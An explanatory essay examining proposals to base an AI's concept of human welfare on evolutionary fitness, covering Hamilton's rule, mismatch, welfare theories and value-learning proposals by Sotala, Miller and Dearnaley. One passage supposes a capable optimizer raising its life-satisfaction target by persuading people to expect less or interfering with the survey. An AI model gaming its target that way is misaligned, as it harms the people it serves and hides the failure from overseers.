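# Why evolutionary fitness is a poor foundation for an AI's concept of human welfare

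## What do "fitness" and "welfare" mean, and why would an AI need a definition of welfare?

In evolutionary biology, fitness is an organism's expected success in passing on its genes. In philosophy, welfare (also called well-being) is what is good for a person in itself. An AI told to promote human welfare needs some account of what welfare is. Several writers have proposed basing that account on evolution: on reproductive success, on what human bodies and minds evolved to do, or on what makes a culture spread.

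Some proposals identify welfare with some form of fitness. Others use evolution only to explain where human values came from, or to limit what could count as a human value. Most objections are stronger against the first kind of proposal, so it is useful to distinguish the two.

### Fitness

The word "expected" matters in the definition because a healthy deer killed by lightning before she breeds was no less fit than her surviving twin. Biologists who defined fitness by actual offspring faced an old objection that "the fittest leave the most offspring" would then be true by definition and explain nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry, most philosophers of biology answer this by treating fitness as a propensity, which an organism can have even if it never breeds, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

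Putting a number on the propensity is harder. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, define absolute fitness as the expected number of surviving offspring over one complete life cycle. Relative fitness compares types within one population. If a type makes up a share p of the population and has relative fitness w, and the population's average is w̄, then its expected share of the next generation is

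p × w / w̄

An asexual population might be split evenly between two types, one averaging 3 surviving offspring and the other 2. The overall average is 2.5, so the first type's share rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 3 / 2.5 = 0.6. If both types had only a fifth as many surviving offspring, averaging 0.6 and 0.4, both would be dying out, but the first type's share would still rise to 0.6. Relative fitness therefore does not distinguish a growing population from a collapsing one, and an organism's relative fitness can rise simply because its rivals do worse.

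Absolute fitness has its own complications, because different measures of it can disagree. In a simple model from Smith and colleagues, an organism that gives birth at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time and dies at a rate of 0.1 leaves 2 offspring on average, and its line grows at a rate of 0.1. If both rates double, it still leaves 2 offspring on average, but its line grows twice as fast. Variation between years also matters. An organism that has two offspring every year has the same average as one that alternates between one and three, but over two years the first line multiplies by four and the second by three. Biologists choose the measure that suits their model, which is harder to do if the measure is meant to represent the human good.

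Inclusive fitness widens the count to relatives. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, introduced it: an organism's own reproduction, plus its effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. Relatedness, r, is about 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for first cousins. Hamilton's rule is that a costly helping behaviour can evolve when

rb > c

where b is the benefit to the relative and c the cost to the helper, both in units of reproduction. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane reportedly joked that he would not die for his brother, but would for two brothers or eight cousins. Both come to exactly one Haldane.

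Red squirrels are a real example. They live alone and chase off their neighbours, so a mother who adopts an orphan doesn't gain a companion. *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels* (Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues, 2010) reports five adoptions among 2,230 litters over 19 years in the Yukon, all of relatives. In one case, the mother already had four pups, and her relatedness to the orphan, r, was 0.368. Here b is the orphan's chance of living to the next spring in the crowded nest, and c is the survival her own pups lose, halved because she shares half her genes with them. The published results imply that b was about 0.212 and c about 0.070. That makes rb about 0.078, so adopting the orphan gave her a net gain of 0.008. Adopting a second orphan would have produced a net loss, and she adopted only one.

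That margin is very small. The relatedness estimate has a standard error of 0.158, and the same sum is negative if relatedness is 0.25, the minimum the family tree supports. The wider pattern is better evidence. In another 29 litters, the mother died with a nursing female within reach, and no female adopted any of the young. Only two of those litters had a nursing relative nearby, and adoption would have been a net loss for both of those females.

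### Adaptation and mismatch

Squirrels don't do this arithmetic. Gorrell and colleagues suspect that a female recognises the orphan's mother while that mother is still alive and relies on that, though they had not tested the idea. Whatever the cue is, relying on it raised fitness often enough in the past for the behaviour to evolve. An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised fitness in past environments, whether or not it does so now.

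*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) uses reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns from rewards, to explain why selection works through cues. An organism cannot learn to maximise its lifetime fitness because it cannot observe it, but it can observe cues such as sweetness, warmth and pain. Suppose each agent has a reward function (a rule for what feels rewarding) and lives in one of a range of environments, and a fitness function scores its life. The optimal reward function is the one whose owners score highest on average across that range, and selection should favour reward functions close to it. Human reward functions were selected in ancestral environments, so when the environment changes, people still find the same things rewarding, even though those things may no longer correlate with fitness.

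The taste for sugar is the usual example of a mismatch, in which an adaptation works badly because the environment has changed. For foragers, sweetness marked ripe fruit and honey, which were concentrated sources of energy when food was often short, and people who sought them out tended to leave more descendants. People still crave sugar now that supermarkets make it plentiful, but eating more of it no longer improves their chances of raising children, and eating too much over a lifetime contributes to tooth decay, obesity and diabetes.

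It will not adjust soon, either. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) estimate in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology* that complex adaptations take hundreds of generations to build, and even farming is too recent to have produced new ones in the mind. Simple changes can happen faster, as when some herding peoples evolved the ability to digest milk as adults. Tooby and Cosmides call organisms "adaptation executers, not fitness pursuers", and their evidence from human behaviour is hard to dismiss. Many men will pay for sex that they hope will not lead to a child, yet sperm banks have to pay men to donate. Across a range of wealthy nations, the people who can afford more children have fewer.

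### Cultural fitness

Practices and beliefs also spread and die out. Researchers who study cultural evolution mostly use "culture" to mean the information people learn from one another, through means such as teaching and imitation. Cultural fitness is how well a practice, a belief or a whole culture survives and spreads, though the term is used for two different things.

The fitness of a cultural practice can mean how well the practice itself spreads. Kline, Waring and Salerno (2017), in *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science*, compare this to contagion, because a catchy tune or a hairstyle can pass from person to person whether or not it benefits them. Fitness can also mean the survival and growth of the group that holds the practice. Their example is hunters who refrain from shooting female animals. Each hunter brings home less meat, but the herd recovers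 faster. If groups with that rule outlast or outgrow their neighbours, the rule spreads with them. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, reviews the theory that this process made humans so cooperative, and finds that competition between cultural groups certainly happens but that the mechanisms the models assume are in doubt.

Neither sense is the same as having children. Celibacy prevents people from having children, yet many have taken it up, and monasteries gain new members by recruiting them. Micheletti (2020), in *Modelling cultural selection on biological fitness*, criticizes cultural group selection theory for failing to separate selection for practices that help people reproduce from selection for practices that spread because people copy them.

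Researchers also disagree about what cultural fitness should count. *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?* (Ramsey and De Block, 2015) defends the concept against critics who think it is beyond repair, but the definitions the paper collects differ a good deal. Some measure how likely a person is to serve as a model for others, and some measure how well an idea survives and multiplies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* entry (2007, revised 2023), researchers still agree on little about what selection and reproduction are in culture. A claim that some practice has high cultural fitness is therefore incomplete until its author states what they counted.

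### Welfare

Welfare concerns what is good *for* someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Giving to charity may be morally good, and whether it is also good for the giver is a separate question. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, and an investigator would need different evidence to apply each one.

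Hedonists hold that welfare is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, weighed an experience by its duration and intensity, so measuring welfare his way means finding out how people feel, how strongly and for how long. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would give you whatever experiences you value most, such as writing a great novel, without your knowing they were unreal. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests they care about more than experience. Hedonists reply that caring about other things may itself be a useful habit, since people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it.

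On desire theories, welfare is actually getting what you want. Someone on an experience machine who wanted to write a novel hasn't got what they wanted, because they haven't written one. Economists adopted this view because pleasures are hard to measure and compare between people, while choices can be observed. The evidence for welfare is then people's choices and stated preferences, but these can mislead. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for more of it every morning, which the user can always satisfy for free. If welfare were the sum of satisfied desires, becoming addicted would make the user better off. Many desire theorists now count only what a person wants for life as a whole, or would want if fully informed. This avoids the problem of the addict, but nobody can observe those desires directly.

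Objective list theorists think some things, perhaps knowledge and friendship, are good for people beyond any pleasure or satisfied desire they bring. An investigator can check whether people have friends and know things without asking how they feel about it. Deciding what belongs on the list is harder and rests on reflective judgement, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that the other two families of theory rest on it too. Perfectionists, following Aristotle, do offer a principle for the list, which is that its items are good because they perfect human nature. This is probably where evolution can enter most easily, since biologists can tell us a good deal about human nature.

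All three rest on a distinction between which things make a life go well and *why* they do. Two people can agree that pleasure is the only good, while one thinks it is good because it is pleasant and the other because it fulfils our nature. Similarly, someone can accept that pleasure evolved to steer animals towards food and mates without thinking that this makes it good.

### What happiness surveys measure

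Researchers mostly measure happiness by asking people about it. For life satisfaction, they ask people to rate their life as a whole, often from 0 to 10. For feelings, they ask how much joy, worry or sadness people had yesterday, or prompt them to report their feelings at moments through the day. For meaning, they ask people whether the things they do seem worthwhile. These measures can give different results. For example, the parent of newborn twins might report that the same week was both miserable and very meaningful.

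A hedonist wants reports of feelings. People rate their life satisfaction against their own standards, which makes the ratings more useful to a desire theorist, but a rating can also rise because the person's standards fell. Some objective lists include meaning. The psychologist Martin Seligman, for instance, has proposed that his field study positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment in place of happiness. All of these surveys are limited, because a contented user of the experience machine would give top marks throughout. It would therefore be a mistake to define welfare as reported happiness, although such reports are evidence about it.

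### Why an AI needs a welfare target

A system that acts on people's behalf has to rank outcomes, and its ranking contains some view of what is good for them, even if nobody wrote it down. A care robot, for example, has to either wake a patient for medication or let the patient sleep. An AI's welfare target is the description of human welfare that developers build or train into it. Developers will often settle for a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what they want.

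Designers could also have the AI learn what humans value from evidence, an approach called value learning, instead of writing its goal by hand. When Sotala surveyed the idea in 2016, proposals ranged from inferring people's goals from their behaviour to Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Sotala objected that none of the proposals satisfactorily defined the values to be learned.

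One of Sotala's examples shows why that is a problem. In a test for small children, a child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, points at one, and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the five even though they understand the rule, so they get two. An AI that inferred preferences directly from choices would conclude that these children prefer fewer treats. To avoid this mistake, it needs some prior idea of how choices relate to what is good for the chooser, which is a large part of what the designers hoped it would learn.

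The choice of target matters more as the system grows more capable. Suppose an assistant's target is its users' reported life satisfaction. A weak assistant can do little more than suggest more sleep and more time with friends, which probably raises both the score and welfare. A much stronger optimizer (a system that searches for the actions that score highest on its target) could also persuade people to expect less from life, or interfere with the survey. Some of those actions may score higher than any real improvement, and a more thorough search is more likely to find them. People would also have less time to notice and stop it.

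A biological definition of welfare appeals to people because it looks scientific and measurable. Researchers can count surviving children, but they have no unit for friendship. The definition also looks neutral between moral views, since a Catholic and a utilitarian may disagree about the good life but are both products of natural selection.

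## Who has proposed to define welfare by evolution, and what do they propose?

Writers who base welfare on biology make claims of very different strength. The strongest is the fitness view, that an organism's welfare is its fitness, or its survival and reproduction. The weaker design view is that an organism fares well when its body and mind work as selection shaped them to, whether or not that still produces offspring. The shared-values view, which applies only to people, is that human values are the likes, dislikes and moral intuitions that most people share because of evolution, and that evolutionary theory can help to identify these values and to tell when they misfire.

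Take a woman who wants no children and is on the contraceptive pill. On the fitness view, the pill makes her worse off. On the design view, it at least counts against the pill that it stops her ovaries from doing what they evolved to do. On the shared-values view she may be doing very well, since she has a partner, sex and some control over her life, all of which people evolved to want. (Robin Hanson and others look to the survival of cultures instead of genes.)

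### Pleasure, survival and reproduction

The best-known argument for tying welfare to biology is Victorian. Herbert Spencer, in *The Data of Ethics* (1879), held that pleasures accompany actions that benefit an organism and pains accompany actions that injure it. By "benefit" he meant whatever prolongs or increases its life. His argument runs as follows:

1. A pleasure is a feeling that a creature tries to bring about and keep. A pain is a feeling that it tries to end and keep away.
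2. Feelings therefore steer behaviour. A creature repeats what it finds pleasant and avoids what it finds painful.
3. Suppose some kind of creature enjoyed what injured it and hated what did it good. It would go on eating poison and refusing food, and it would soon die out.
4. The kinds that survive must therefore be those in which, on average, pleasure goes with activities that sustain life and pain with activities that destroy it.
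5. Among the survivors, the kinds whose feelings match their needs most closely do best, so the match tends to improve.

The argument is about averages, so one poisonous berry that tastes good is no objection to it.

Spencer was a hedonist who thought that pleasure, rather than survival, makes a life good, so he was less extreme than his reputation. If pleasure goes with whatever sustains life, a hedonist can use the laws of biology to work out which actions will make people happy, without adding up pleasures case by case. G. E. Moore later accused Spencer of treating "more evolved" as if it meant "better", but the selection argument doesn't depend on that step.

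The argument does have other gaps. Selection favours reproduction, but Spencer took it to favour the creature's own life, and the two often differ. The argument also only compares feelings with one another. A creature that felt mildly miserable when fed and extremely miserable when starving would look for food as keenly as one that enjoyed its meals. So even if steps 1 to 4 are right, they don't show that the survivors are happy.

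Spencer knew that the match between pleasure and benefit was poor among the people around him. He blamed the shift from a warlike to an industrial way of life, and he expected human nature to adjust until people found everything society required of them pleasant. He expected this partly because he believed that children inherit the habits their parents acquire. Without such inheritance, human nature would adjust far too slowly to keep up with industrial society.

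The economist Terence Burnham and the biologist Jay Phelan start from nearly the same premise but trust pleasure less. In *Biological welfare economics* (2023), they hold that selection shaped all human emotions solely to change behaviour in ways that maximise relative reproductive success. They conclude that people's own assessments of their happiness are poor evidence of how well a society is doing. This conclusion undermines welfare economics, which judges societies by those assessments.

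One of Burnham and Phelan's test cases is a country that gives half its people extra food, cars and appliances and leaves the other half with exactly what they had. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone happier and nobody less happy. This change may not qualify, because if feelings serve *relative* success, the people who got nothing may well feel worse off. Burnham and Phelan do not offer fitness as a better measure, and they say the life sciences do not and cannot provide a replacement.

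Animal welfare scientists have come closest to defining welfare by evolutionary fitness. They had a practical reason to, since farmers and legislators wanted to know whether cages harm hens, and hens can't report how they feel. *A Scientific Conception of Animal Welfare that Reflects Ethical Concerns* (Fraser, Weary and colleagues, 1997) collects definitions that scientists had proposed. Broom wrote that poor welfare occurs when an animal's fitness has fallen or is clearly going to fall. McGlone wrote that an animal's welfare is poor *only* when its physiology is so disturbed that survival or reproduction suffers. Unlike Broom's wording, McGlone's rules out other kinds of poor welfare. By his definition, a sow who is in pain every day but stays healthy and produces her litters on schedule has no welfare problem.

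Baxter reached a similar conclusion by Spencer's reasoning. He thought that welfare depends on feelings such as hunger, thirst, boredom and sexual frustration. Those feelings evolved because they motivated animals to do things that promote fitness, so he thought fitness should be a good guide to them. He added that the main features of fitness, such as the number and quality of offspring, are also what farmers count as productivity. If he were right, farmers could use productivity to judge their animals' welfare.

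This sometimes works, as with chronically underfed animals, which feel hungry, breed badly and make the farmer less money. Feeding them properly fixes all three problems. Fraser and colleagues reply that it fails when an animal still has urges that its surroundings have made useless. A sow about to give birth in a bare pen becomes restless and destructive, probably because she strongly wants to build a nest. Restrained sows on small rations repeat the same movements for hours. Young pigs suck and chew their penmates, apparently because they have nothing to root in. These are among the most common complaints about pig farming, yet the pigs may be growing and breeding well. Baxter noticed the problem, but his only example was the urge to escape from predators.

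Fraser and colleagues also cite an observation by Stafleu and others that scientists who have to work with a value-laden concept tend to redefine it as something they already measure, such as hormone levels, disease or fitness. The question then looks purely empirical, which makes it harder to see that somebody has still decided that reproduction is what matters.

The fitness view has come up mostly in passing as a goal for AI. In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that maybe AI systems should serve the interests of the germ line, the sperm and egg cells through which genes pass from one generation to the next. He was drawing on an evolutionary theory in which the rest of the body, including the brain, is a disposable vehicle that protects and feeds those cells. Miller left the idea for another essay and didn't say what such an AI would do. An AI that followed the idea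 literally would have no reason to care about a childless seventy-year-old unless that person was helping relatives to reproduce.

### What selection designed an organism to do

In *Welfare by design* (1996), Barnard and Hurst, two zoologists at the University of Nottingham, argue that selection designs organisms for self-expenditure, meaning that they use up their bodies in order to reproduce. They reject the idea that an animal's good lies in its own survival. How much organisms hold back for their own survival depends on their life history, the pattern of growth, breeding and death typical of the species. Humans live a long time and hold back a lot. In their view, scientists who treat "stress" and "coping" as general measures of welfare are projecting the priorities of a long-lived species onto all the others.

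Male antechinuses, small marsupials from Australia, are an extreme case of self-expenditure. They mate for two or three weeks while their stress hormones surge and their immune systems collapse, then die, usually before they are a year old. A vet who judged welfare by hormone levels would call this a disaster. On Barnard and Hurst's approach, the antechinus is presumably doing what selection designed it to do.

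Barnard and Hurst contend that welfare can be interpreted only in terms of what natural selection designed an organism to do and how circumstances affect that design. They think that states like suffering evolved as a general response to harmful situations for which an animal has no specific adaptation. Such states are private and may be quite unlike ours, so Barnard and Hurst doubt that anyone will soon measure them directly. They would instead study the animal's decision rules, which evolved to set priorities such as when to feed and when to flee. If circumstances interfere with those rules, suffering is likely.

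The same reasoning implies that an animal may *not* be suffering in a situation that selection prepared it for, however nasty it looks to us. In India Environment Portal's *Biology of suffering*, a news report on the paper, the vet Carolina Manser objected that the zoologists had no evidence that a mouse fleeing a cat isn't suffering. "I would rather give the benefit of doubt to the Mouse," she said. Another critic doubted that anyone could work out what a particular animal's decision rules are.

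Manser seems to be right about the mouse. Running away is a specific adaptation to being chased, but fear may well be part of how that adaptation works. A deeper problem is that if organisms evolved to use themselves up, one that is working perfectly may be destroying itself. Barnard and Hurst partly accept this, since they list the importance of individual well-being among the questionable assumptions of their field. A zoologist can reasonably say that selection doesn't act for the good of individual mice, but a theory of welfare can't leave that good out, because welfare is what is good for the individual.

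The zoologist Marian Dawkins uses much the same biology but does not define welfare by evolution. In *A user's guide to animal welfare science* (2005), she distinguishes direct threats to fitness, such as disease, from anticipated ones. A healthy animal with no predator in sight may still be desperate for cover, because those of its ancestors that felt afraid in the open and hid were more likely to survive. On her account, an animal has good welfare if it is healthy and has what it wants. Evolution explains why animals fall ill and why they want what they want, but assessing their welfare does not require counting their offspring.

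Researchers can instead test what the animals want. In one experiment that Dawkins describes, caged mink kept pushing open a door to reach a water bath even when researchers weighted it. They would not make the same effort to reach an empty cage or one full of new objects. In another experiment, lame broiler chickens learned to choose the colour of food that contained a painkiller, while healthy birds showed no preference. Dawkins cautions that neither kind of evidence proves conscious feeling, since an engineer could build a vehicle that "preferred" whichever lubricant had given it the best fuel consumption.

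She also points out that people generally regard a humane death as less of a welfare problem than causing fear, pain or frustration to a healthy animal. If welfare were fitness, the death would be the worse problem, because it ends the animal's reproduction, while a fright may not affect it at all.

Dawkins would also give a different answer about Manser's mouse. She writes that being chased by a predator is natural for most wild animals but not obviously good for their welfare. The mouse plainly wants to be somewhere else. Her test has its own difficulty, because animals don't always choose what is best for their long-term health. When health and wants conflict, she recommends collecting more kinds of evidence, but that won't settle how much health and wants should each count.

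Fraser and colleagues likewise use adaptation to sort welfare problems, not to define welfare. They describe three ways in which an animal's adaptations can fail to fit its surroundings:

- The animal has an adaptation that it no longer needs. A calf fed from a bucket gets enough milk but still has a strong urge to suck.
- The animal needs an adaptation that it doesn't have. A pig in polluted air may develop lung damage without seeming to notice.
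- The animal has the right adaptation, but it isn't strong enough. A pig in severe cold huddles, and is still both miserable and ill.

The calf feels bad although its body works well, while the pig has damaged lungs but doesn't feel bad. Fraser and colleagues count both as welfare problems because they never claimed that welfare consists only of feelings or only of functioning.

Miller's main proposal applies the design view to AI. Human bodies contain thousands of adaptations that the brain has no information about, such as defences against cancer and the systems that regulate blood sugar. Miller argues that these adaptations have implicit "values", and that AI systems should align with them as well as with what people say they want. He compares the adaptations to a thermostat, which has a goal in the sense that we can see what temperature it maintains. Since organs can't state their values,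 an AI would have to learn them from evolutionary biology and medicine.

Miller supports this with arithmetic. The brain is about 2% of the body's weight, about 0.5% of its cells and one of some 78 organs, so an AI aligned only with brains might leave about 99% of each of us unrepresented. This will persuade only people who already think that organs' interests should count. The thermostat comparison doesn't help much either, because a thermostat has a goal in Miller's sense, but a cold house isn't bad *for the thermostat*. Bacteria also have goals in this sense, including one of Miller's own examples, *Helicobacter pylori*, which is well adapted to living in stomachs and can cause ulcers there. An AI needs some reason to favor the stomach over the bacterium, and the fact that the stomach evolved is not enough, because the bacterium did too.

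Miller's example of a self-driving car is more persuasive. In the instant before a crash, the car's AI can use the brakes, steering and airbags to influence which injuries the passengers suffer. Miller, a professor, would want it to protect his eyes, brain and hands. A dancer might put more weight on knees, ankles and spine, and a parent might care most about the baby in the back seat. If an elderly passenger had just had a hip replaced, the car's AI should have that information and protect the hip. Passengers would have no time to explain all this, and few know enough anatomy to do so.

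This is a good argument for teaching biology to cars, but the priorities in the example come from people's jobs and from whom they love. A car can use biology to predict what an impact would do to the professor's hand, but the injury matters because of what the professor plans to do with the hand. Miller's point is strongest for people who can't express any wishes, such as newborn babies and patients in a coma, because their bodily needs are often the best evidence of what is good for them.

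Cases are harder when the body and the stated wish conflict. Miller describes a girl with anorexia who says she shouldn't eat, and a student who wants to kill himself after failing some classes and losing his girlfriend. He suggests that in both cases the body is "voting" to live, and that an AI might do well to listen to it. He also describes a dying patient in severe pain who wants to stop fighting, and a firefighter who risks death to save others. In those cases, he thinks people might want the AI to follow the brain's preference. He gives no rule for telling these cases apart, and the body's adaptations can't supply one, because the patient's body is fighting to survive just as the student's is. The difference seems to be that the patient would still want the same thing after reflection, and the student probably wouldn't.

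### Human values as shared adaptations

Roger Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post from late 2025, is the most careful of the AI proposals. Dearnaley imagines AIs that are aligned well enough to want to learn human values, and so ask their makers what "human values" means. He finds coherent extrapolated volition too vague an answer, since nobody knows whether the extrapolation would settle on one result. He would refer the AIs to evolutionary psychology, the study of how selection shaped minds and behaviour.

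He defines human values as whatever evolved adaptations people have, as social animals, for preferring some outcomes to others. Some are simple tastes, such as liking flowers, seashores and temperatures around 75°F (24°C). Some serve a person's own inclusive fitness, such as wanting all the money in every bank vault in town. Others are evolved compromises that let people live together, such as the sense that most of that money belongs to someone else.

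Dearnaley says explicitly that this is a claim about what people value, not about what is objectively good. When he writes that people "should" do something, he usually means that humans tend, for evolutionary reasons, to judge that they should. This avoids many philosophical problems, but it leaves a gap between what people value and what is good for them. Many people value revenge, for example, though it often does them no good.

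He also doesn't think that evolved values rank every possible outcome. They give only an approximate partial ordering, in which some outcomes are better than others and some pairs have no ranking. A utility function u, which assigns every outcome a number, is compatible with that ordering if, whenever shared human intuitions rank outcome A above outcome B,

u(A) > u(B)

Suppose there are three possible outcomes: a society that puts individual rights first (R), a society that puts group cohesion first (C), and human extinction (E). Shared intuitions rank R and C above E but don't settle which of the two is better. Of the six ways to order these outcomes without ties, two are compatible with those intuitions: R, C, E and C, R, E. An AI that would turn everyone into paperclips ranks E at the top, so its utility function is not compatible with them.

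Dearnaley regards this looseness as realistic, because human societies do differ about how to balance rights and cohesion. But someone still has to choose among the compatible functions, and the choice affects more than the balance between R and C. Suppose that society is now at C, u(E) is 0 and u(R) is 10. A gamble with a 60% chance of R and a 40% chance of extinction then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6. An AI that maximises expected utility would take this gamble if u(C) were 5 but not if it were 9, although both values fit the ordering. Dearnaley would prevent such gambles by treating survival as a hard constraint and avoiding irreversible choices. That is sensible, but a ranking of outcomes alone can't express these rules.

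His proposal also includes an account of when people's values are mistaken. The mistakes come from mismatch, and Dearnaley too uses the taste for sugar as an example. He expects the AIs to ask whether, in such cases, they should respect the values people have now, the values people would have if they were perfectly evolved for their current environment, or some compromise. They could also invent better versions of Ozempic. He notes that even the perfectly evolved values are "still not your actual evolutionary fitness", only the best approximation to it that evolution could fit into a human brain.

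That disclaimer separates him from the fitness view, but he still uses fitness to decide which values are errors. A value misfires when it is maladaptive, meaning that it lowers fitness. A taste for sugar looks like an obvious error because what is bad for fitness here is also bad for health. Contraception is different. People who were perfectly evolved for the present would probably dislike the pill, and men would donate sperm without being paid. By that standard, a healthy couple who could afford four children and are happy with one have made the same kind of mistake as someone who overeats until they have a heart attack.

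Dearnaley avoids this conclusion because, in practice, he lets people's reflection rather than evolutionary theory decide which misfires to correct. He says the theory doesn't really answer what to do about maladaptive values, because it predicts best when a species is in equilibrium with its environment, and humans are not. He looks instead at societies, which let people do as they like when the stakes are low and add warning labels, nagging and shame as the stakes rise. Most people want this, because they like sugar but also want to stay alive. So where an adaptation no longer fits and there is no easy fix, he would have the AIs discuss with us what we would want if we knew more and thought faster, and also "were more evolved", though only up to a point.

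Dearnaley is less cautious when he applies the theory of error to AI itself. He argues that moral concern for others evolved among creatures with evolved interests of their own, whereas AIs are built. He concludes that giving moral weight to AIs is a maladaptive mistake, and a dangerous one, because it could lead people to hand power to systems that are not yet fully aligned. One commenter replied that this may hold for whoever controls how an AI is built, but that most people have no such control and might do well to treat AIs cooperatively. Many people would say that whether AIs deserve moral concern depends on whether they can suffer, which Dearnaley deliberately leaves out of his test.

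Another commenter raised two broader objections. One was that human values conflict, both within a person and between people, so "human values" can't be what is good or right. Dearnaley answered that his definition covers only the values that the great majority share and leaves the rest open. It could also include conditional values. For example, if people who grow up in dangerous times turn out to care more about cohesion, that tendency might itself be an adaptation. The commenter thought the split is closer to 50–50 on the questions politics has to settle, where people can't each have their own way. If so, Dearnaley's definition gives the least guidance where people most need it. It would still rule out killing everyone, which Dearnaley regards as the first thing to get right.

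The same critic objected that evolved values include some nasty ones, such as ambition, dominance and loyalty to one's own tribe, and that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. On dominance, Dearnaley agreed that an AI with human drives would be dangerous. He wants an AI that serves human values without a survival instinct or ambitions of its own. Such an AI wouldn't seek power for itself, but it could still help one person dominate others. To prevent that, he has to rely on the evolved sense of fairness, which he takes to mean that every member of a society counts equally.

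Dearnaley said the objection about tribalism was true of the savannah. But he argued that in a connected world of eight billion people with nuclear weapons, an intelligent person has reason to treat the whole species as the tribe, and our pets too, because extinction is permanent. In his view, the old habit of thinking in groups of one or two hundred is no longer adaptive. The critic pointed out that technologically advanced tribes are destroying each other right now. It is also unclear for whom tribalism is maladaptive, because although it puts the species at risk, the winners of a war may leave more descendants than they would have in peace, and selection works mostly through such differences in reproduction. Dearnaley's conclusion is humane, but he reaches it by thinking about consequences, not from the disposition that evolved.

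Another commenter said the proposal looked like a continuation of coherent extrapolated volition, since Dearnaley identifies human values through evolutionary psychology and then extrapolates them anyway. Dearnaley largely agreed. He thinks our willingness to reflect on our values and change them is itself a human adaptation, and that Yudkowsky's mistake was to treat it as the whole answer. He admitted that he had oversimplified by calling his post an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, and that calling it a set of additions would have been more accurate, though much wordier.

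## Is what raises a person's fitness good for that person?

On the fitness view, whatever raises a person's fitness is good for that person, because welfare and fitness are the same thing. This is a much stronger claim than that the two tend to go together, as when healthy people usually leave more descendants than sick people. A single life that goes well with low fitness, or badly with high fitness, would refute it, however many other cases fit it. Fitness might still be a useful proxy for welfare.

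### Who benefits from selection

Something is good for you only if it benefits you, and natural selection can favour traits that don't. A gene variant becomes more common when its carriers pass on more copies of their genes than other individuals do. Sometimes an animal passes on the most copies by wearing itself out, as male antechinuses do in their only mating season.

Counting relatives makes the problem worse. Suppose a man can rescue his three brothers from a flooded river but will drown doing it. If all four would otherwise have had equally large families, Hamilton's rule gives rb = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and c = 1, so the rescue raises his inclusive fitness. If inclusive fitness were welfare, he would be better off drowning than letting his brothers die. Most people would say that he gave up nearly everything for their sake. Equating fitness with welfare rules out calling this a sacrifice,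 because it implies that anyone who dies to save enough relatives is better off for it.

Fitness can diverge from welfare even if it counts only a person's own children. Suppose one sister has eight children, all of whom thrive, and dies at 35 giving birth to the last, while the other has two children and a long, happy life. The first sister's fitness is four times as high, but hardly anyone would choose her life for a friend.

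Bloomfield (2021), in *Naturalistic Moral Realism and Evolutionary Biology*, rejects the view that organisms are mere vehicles for genes. He relies on multilevel selection theory, according to which selection can act on groups as well as on genes, so a trait's purpose need not be only to copy DNA. Even if he is right about the biology, this doesn't help the man in the river. It adds the group to the possible beneficiaries of a trait, but a trait that benefits the group can still harm individual members, as can one that benefits genes.

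### Everyone's share cannot rise at once

Relative fitness is also a poor measure of welfare because it compares a type's success with that of the rest of the population, so one type's share can rise only if another's falls. Suppose a city gets clean water and infant deaths fall by half in every family. If the families all started with the same risk, everyone's relative fitness stays the same. If relative fitness were welfare, clean water would have done these families no good, and no improvement could benefit everybody.

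Selection can even make a whole population worse at reproducing. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (Sotala, 2023) gives an example from a textbook. Some fruit bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die. The new trees get the water and nutrients this frees up, so they spread. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another, and each has to put energy into a trunk instead of fruit, so they have fewer offspring than the bushes did.

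A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, a 2023 post by Jacob Cannell, describes a gene that works the same way. Each copy slightly lowers everyone's reproduction, but carriers always reproduce a little more than non-carriers. For example, suppose a share p of an asexual population carries the gene, and carriers average 1.6 − p surviving offspring while non-carriers average 1.5 − p. Carriers always average 0.1 more offspring, so the gene spreads. Before it appeared, the average was 1.5 and the population was growing. Once everyone carries it, the average is 0.6 and the population is dying out.

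Absolute fitness avoids the problem of shares, since everyone can have more surviving children at the same time, but only until the population reaches the limits of its space and food. In any population of steady size, couples average about two children who survive to have children of their own. This holds both in a village where couples typically have eight children and six die young, and in one where they have two and raise both. If absolute fitness were the measure of welfare, the two villages would be equally well off.

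### A fertility doctor, a donor and a translator

Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that the best way to have as many offspring as possible would probably be to donate as much sperm as you could or to become an egg donor. He writes that most people don't do this because they happen not to have "any great desire for reproductive success abstractly conceived".

Donald Cline, a fertility doctor in Indianapolis, had more children than almost anyone by secretly inseminating patients with his own sperm. He had told them that the donors were medical residents and that he used each donor for only three pregnancies. He has never explained why he used his own sperm. In 2022, Newsweek reported 94 children, born between 1972 and 1988, and expected the number to rise. Prosecutors didn't charge him for the inseminations, but a court fined him $500 for obstructing justice by denying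 everything to investigators.

In a population of steady size, the average person has about two surviving children, so Cline had roughly 47 times as many. If welfare were fitness, he would be one of the best-off men alive. He doesn't seem to see it that way. In a recording, he said, "I don't look at these people and consider them to be my children."

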